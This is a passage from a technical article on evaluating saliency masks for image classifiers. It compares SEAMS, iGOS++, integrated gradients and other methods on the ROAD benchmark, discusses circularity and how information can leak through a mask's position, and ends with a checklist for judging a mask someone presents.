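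A mask can also leak information through its position if it hides the feature that determined which region it shows. For example, a scan might have a tag in the corner, L or R, that determines whether the left or the right patch decides the diagnosis. The mask shows only the patch that counts and omits the tag, although the model used both. If the tag and patches each independently take either value with equal probability, an abnormal left patch on its own implies illness with a probability of 0.75. Someone who knows how the mask was made can be certain of the illness, because the mask's position reveals the tag.

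Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that Reveal All through the Definition of Encoding*, give a general definition of encoding that covers such cases. They prove that existing tests, including ROAR and EVAL-X, can fail to rank explanations that don't encode the answer above those that do, and they propose a score that ranks them correctly.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Trędowicz and colleagues compared SEAMS with nine other methods. One of their tests, ROAD, fills each removed pixel by interpolating between the visible ones and adding noise, so that the edited image looks less artificial. For the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the class probabilities, in per cent, were:

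| | Only the top 10% kept (higher is better) | Least relevant pixels removed first (higher is better) | Most relevant pixels removed first (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 74.2 | 80.2 | 39.7 |
| iGOS++ | 42.8 | 76.2 | 27.4 |
| Extremal perturbations | 23.7 | 70.4 | 44.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 51.0 | 83.1 | 51.2 |
| LeGrad (a method for transformers) | 26.0 | 71.3 | 23.2 |

The last two columns are averages over the whole range of removal. A different method does best in each column. SEAMS searches for a small sufficient region, and it wins the test of small sufficient regions by a wide margin. It falls behind iGOS++, which also optimises for deletion, when the most relevant pixels are removed first. This is the same circularity as in the 2017 results, except that the advantage now goes to a method that searches for a sufficient region.

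Trędowicz and colleagues call it "circular" to score a mask on the network that produced it, and they tried to avoid this by scoring masks on a second network. They also included two controls that use no information about the model. With 10% of the pixels kept and masks made for the transformer ViT-S/16, the class probabilities, in per cent, were:

| | Scored on ViT-S/16 | Scored on ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|
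| SEAMS | 58.8 | 53.6 |
| Randomly scattered pixels | 51.6 | 43.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 28.3 | 28.1 |
| Solid box at the centre | 13.5 | 17.4 |

The SEAMS masks transfer fairly well to other networks, but a test on another network can't establish that a mask is faithful to the original one. If the original network relies on an unusual cue, such as snow to recognise wolves, a faithful mask should do badly on a network that doesn't use that cue.

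The random-pixel control does far better than integrated gradients, because ROAD can reconstruct much of the picture from evenly scattered pixels. It can't reliably reconstruct the area around a solid box. ROAD therefore favours scattered masks, and the low figure for extremal perturbations in the earlier table may be largely due to their compact shape. On ViT-S/16, SEAMS is only seven points ahead of random scatter.

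Longer optimisation also made the result worse. On 100 images, the ROAD score with 10% of pixels kept fell from 79.6 after 50 steps to 73.1 after 500. Trędowicz and colleagues explain that a longer search gives a sparser mask, which ranks fewer pixels. If a mask marks only 2% of the image, the other 8% kept in the test are pixels that the mask hardly distinguishes.

SEAMS had a smaller lead on a private collection of eye photographs from premature babies. With the least relevant pixels removed first, it scored 65.89, while SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored 62.79. The difference was not statistically significant.

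Karimzadeh and colleagues measured faithfulness as a correlation between the importance a map gives to parts of the image and the fall in the prediction when those parts change. A value of 1 would be perfect and 0 means no relationship. They write that their contours keep a positive correlation on DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels. The main text and the appendix give different figures for the 100 ImageNet images:

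| | Main text | Appendix, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Extremal contour | 0.045 | −0.033 (−0.118 to 0.051) |
| Smooth mask | −0.052 | 0.010 (−0.060 to 0.081) |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.014 | −0.041 (−0.124 to 0.042) |
| Integrated gradients | −0.016 | 0.000 (−0.096 to 0.095) |
| Gradient SHAP (a relative of integrated gradients) | 0.005 | −0.050 (−0.143 to 0.042) |

On DINO, the contour is the best of the five in the main text but has a negative value in the appendix. All five intervals include zero, so the data don't support any ranking. For ResNet-50, the two sets of figures agree. The smooth mask's correlation is 0.091, which is very weak, though its interval excludes zero. The contour's correlation is 0.050, and its interval includes zero.

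Formby and colleagues compared their predicted masks with occlusion maps on 500 ImageNet images. The insertion scores were almost equal, at 57.46% for the masks and 57.20% for occlusion, and the deletion scores were 16.01% and 18.66%. They filled removed pixels with the same kind of noise as in training, so the images resembled ones the classifier had already processed. The insertion curve levelled off with about half the pixels visible, so these masks are far from minimal.

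### Judging a mask that someone else presents

1. Find out which output the mask explains, whether the search deleted or preserved, and what replaced the missing pixels. A preservation mask made with blur supports only the claim that this region plus a blurred background is enough.
2. Ask for four scores: the intact image, the fully replaced image, the marked region alone and the image without that region. Suppose they are 0.90, 0.30, 0.85 and 0.80. The region is then nearly sufficient but hardly necessary, and the background supplies 0.30 without any help from the mask.
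3. Repeat the edit with a replacement that the search did not use.
4. Move the mask to a few other places and compare the scores. For a ranking test such as ROAD, include both scattered pixels and a solid block as controls.
5. Apply a preservation mask to a plain grey image, with the same replacement around it. If the class probability rises above that of the replacement alone, the outline of the mask is itself acting as evidence.
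6. Make a second mask for the runner-up class. If it is equally persuasive, the first one overstates the model's confidence.
7. If a network predicted the mask, ask whether the classifier trained on such masks. If it did, score the masks with a network that has seen only random ones.
8. Compare any benchmark result with the objective. A deletion method that wins on deletion has shown that its optimiser works, so look at insertion and at the uncertainty intervals.
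9. Ask how many images and runs the presenter looked at before choosing this one.
10. Don't accept or reject the mask because of how it looks. If it marks the spoon beside the chocolate sauce, blur the spoon and then the jar, and compare the scores.
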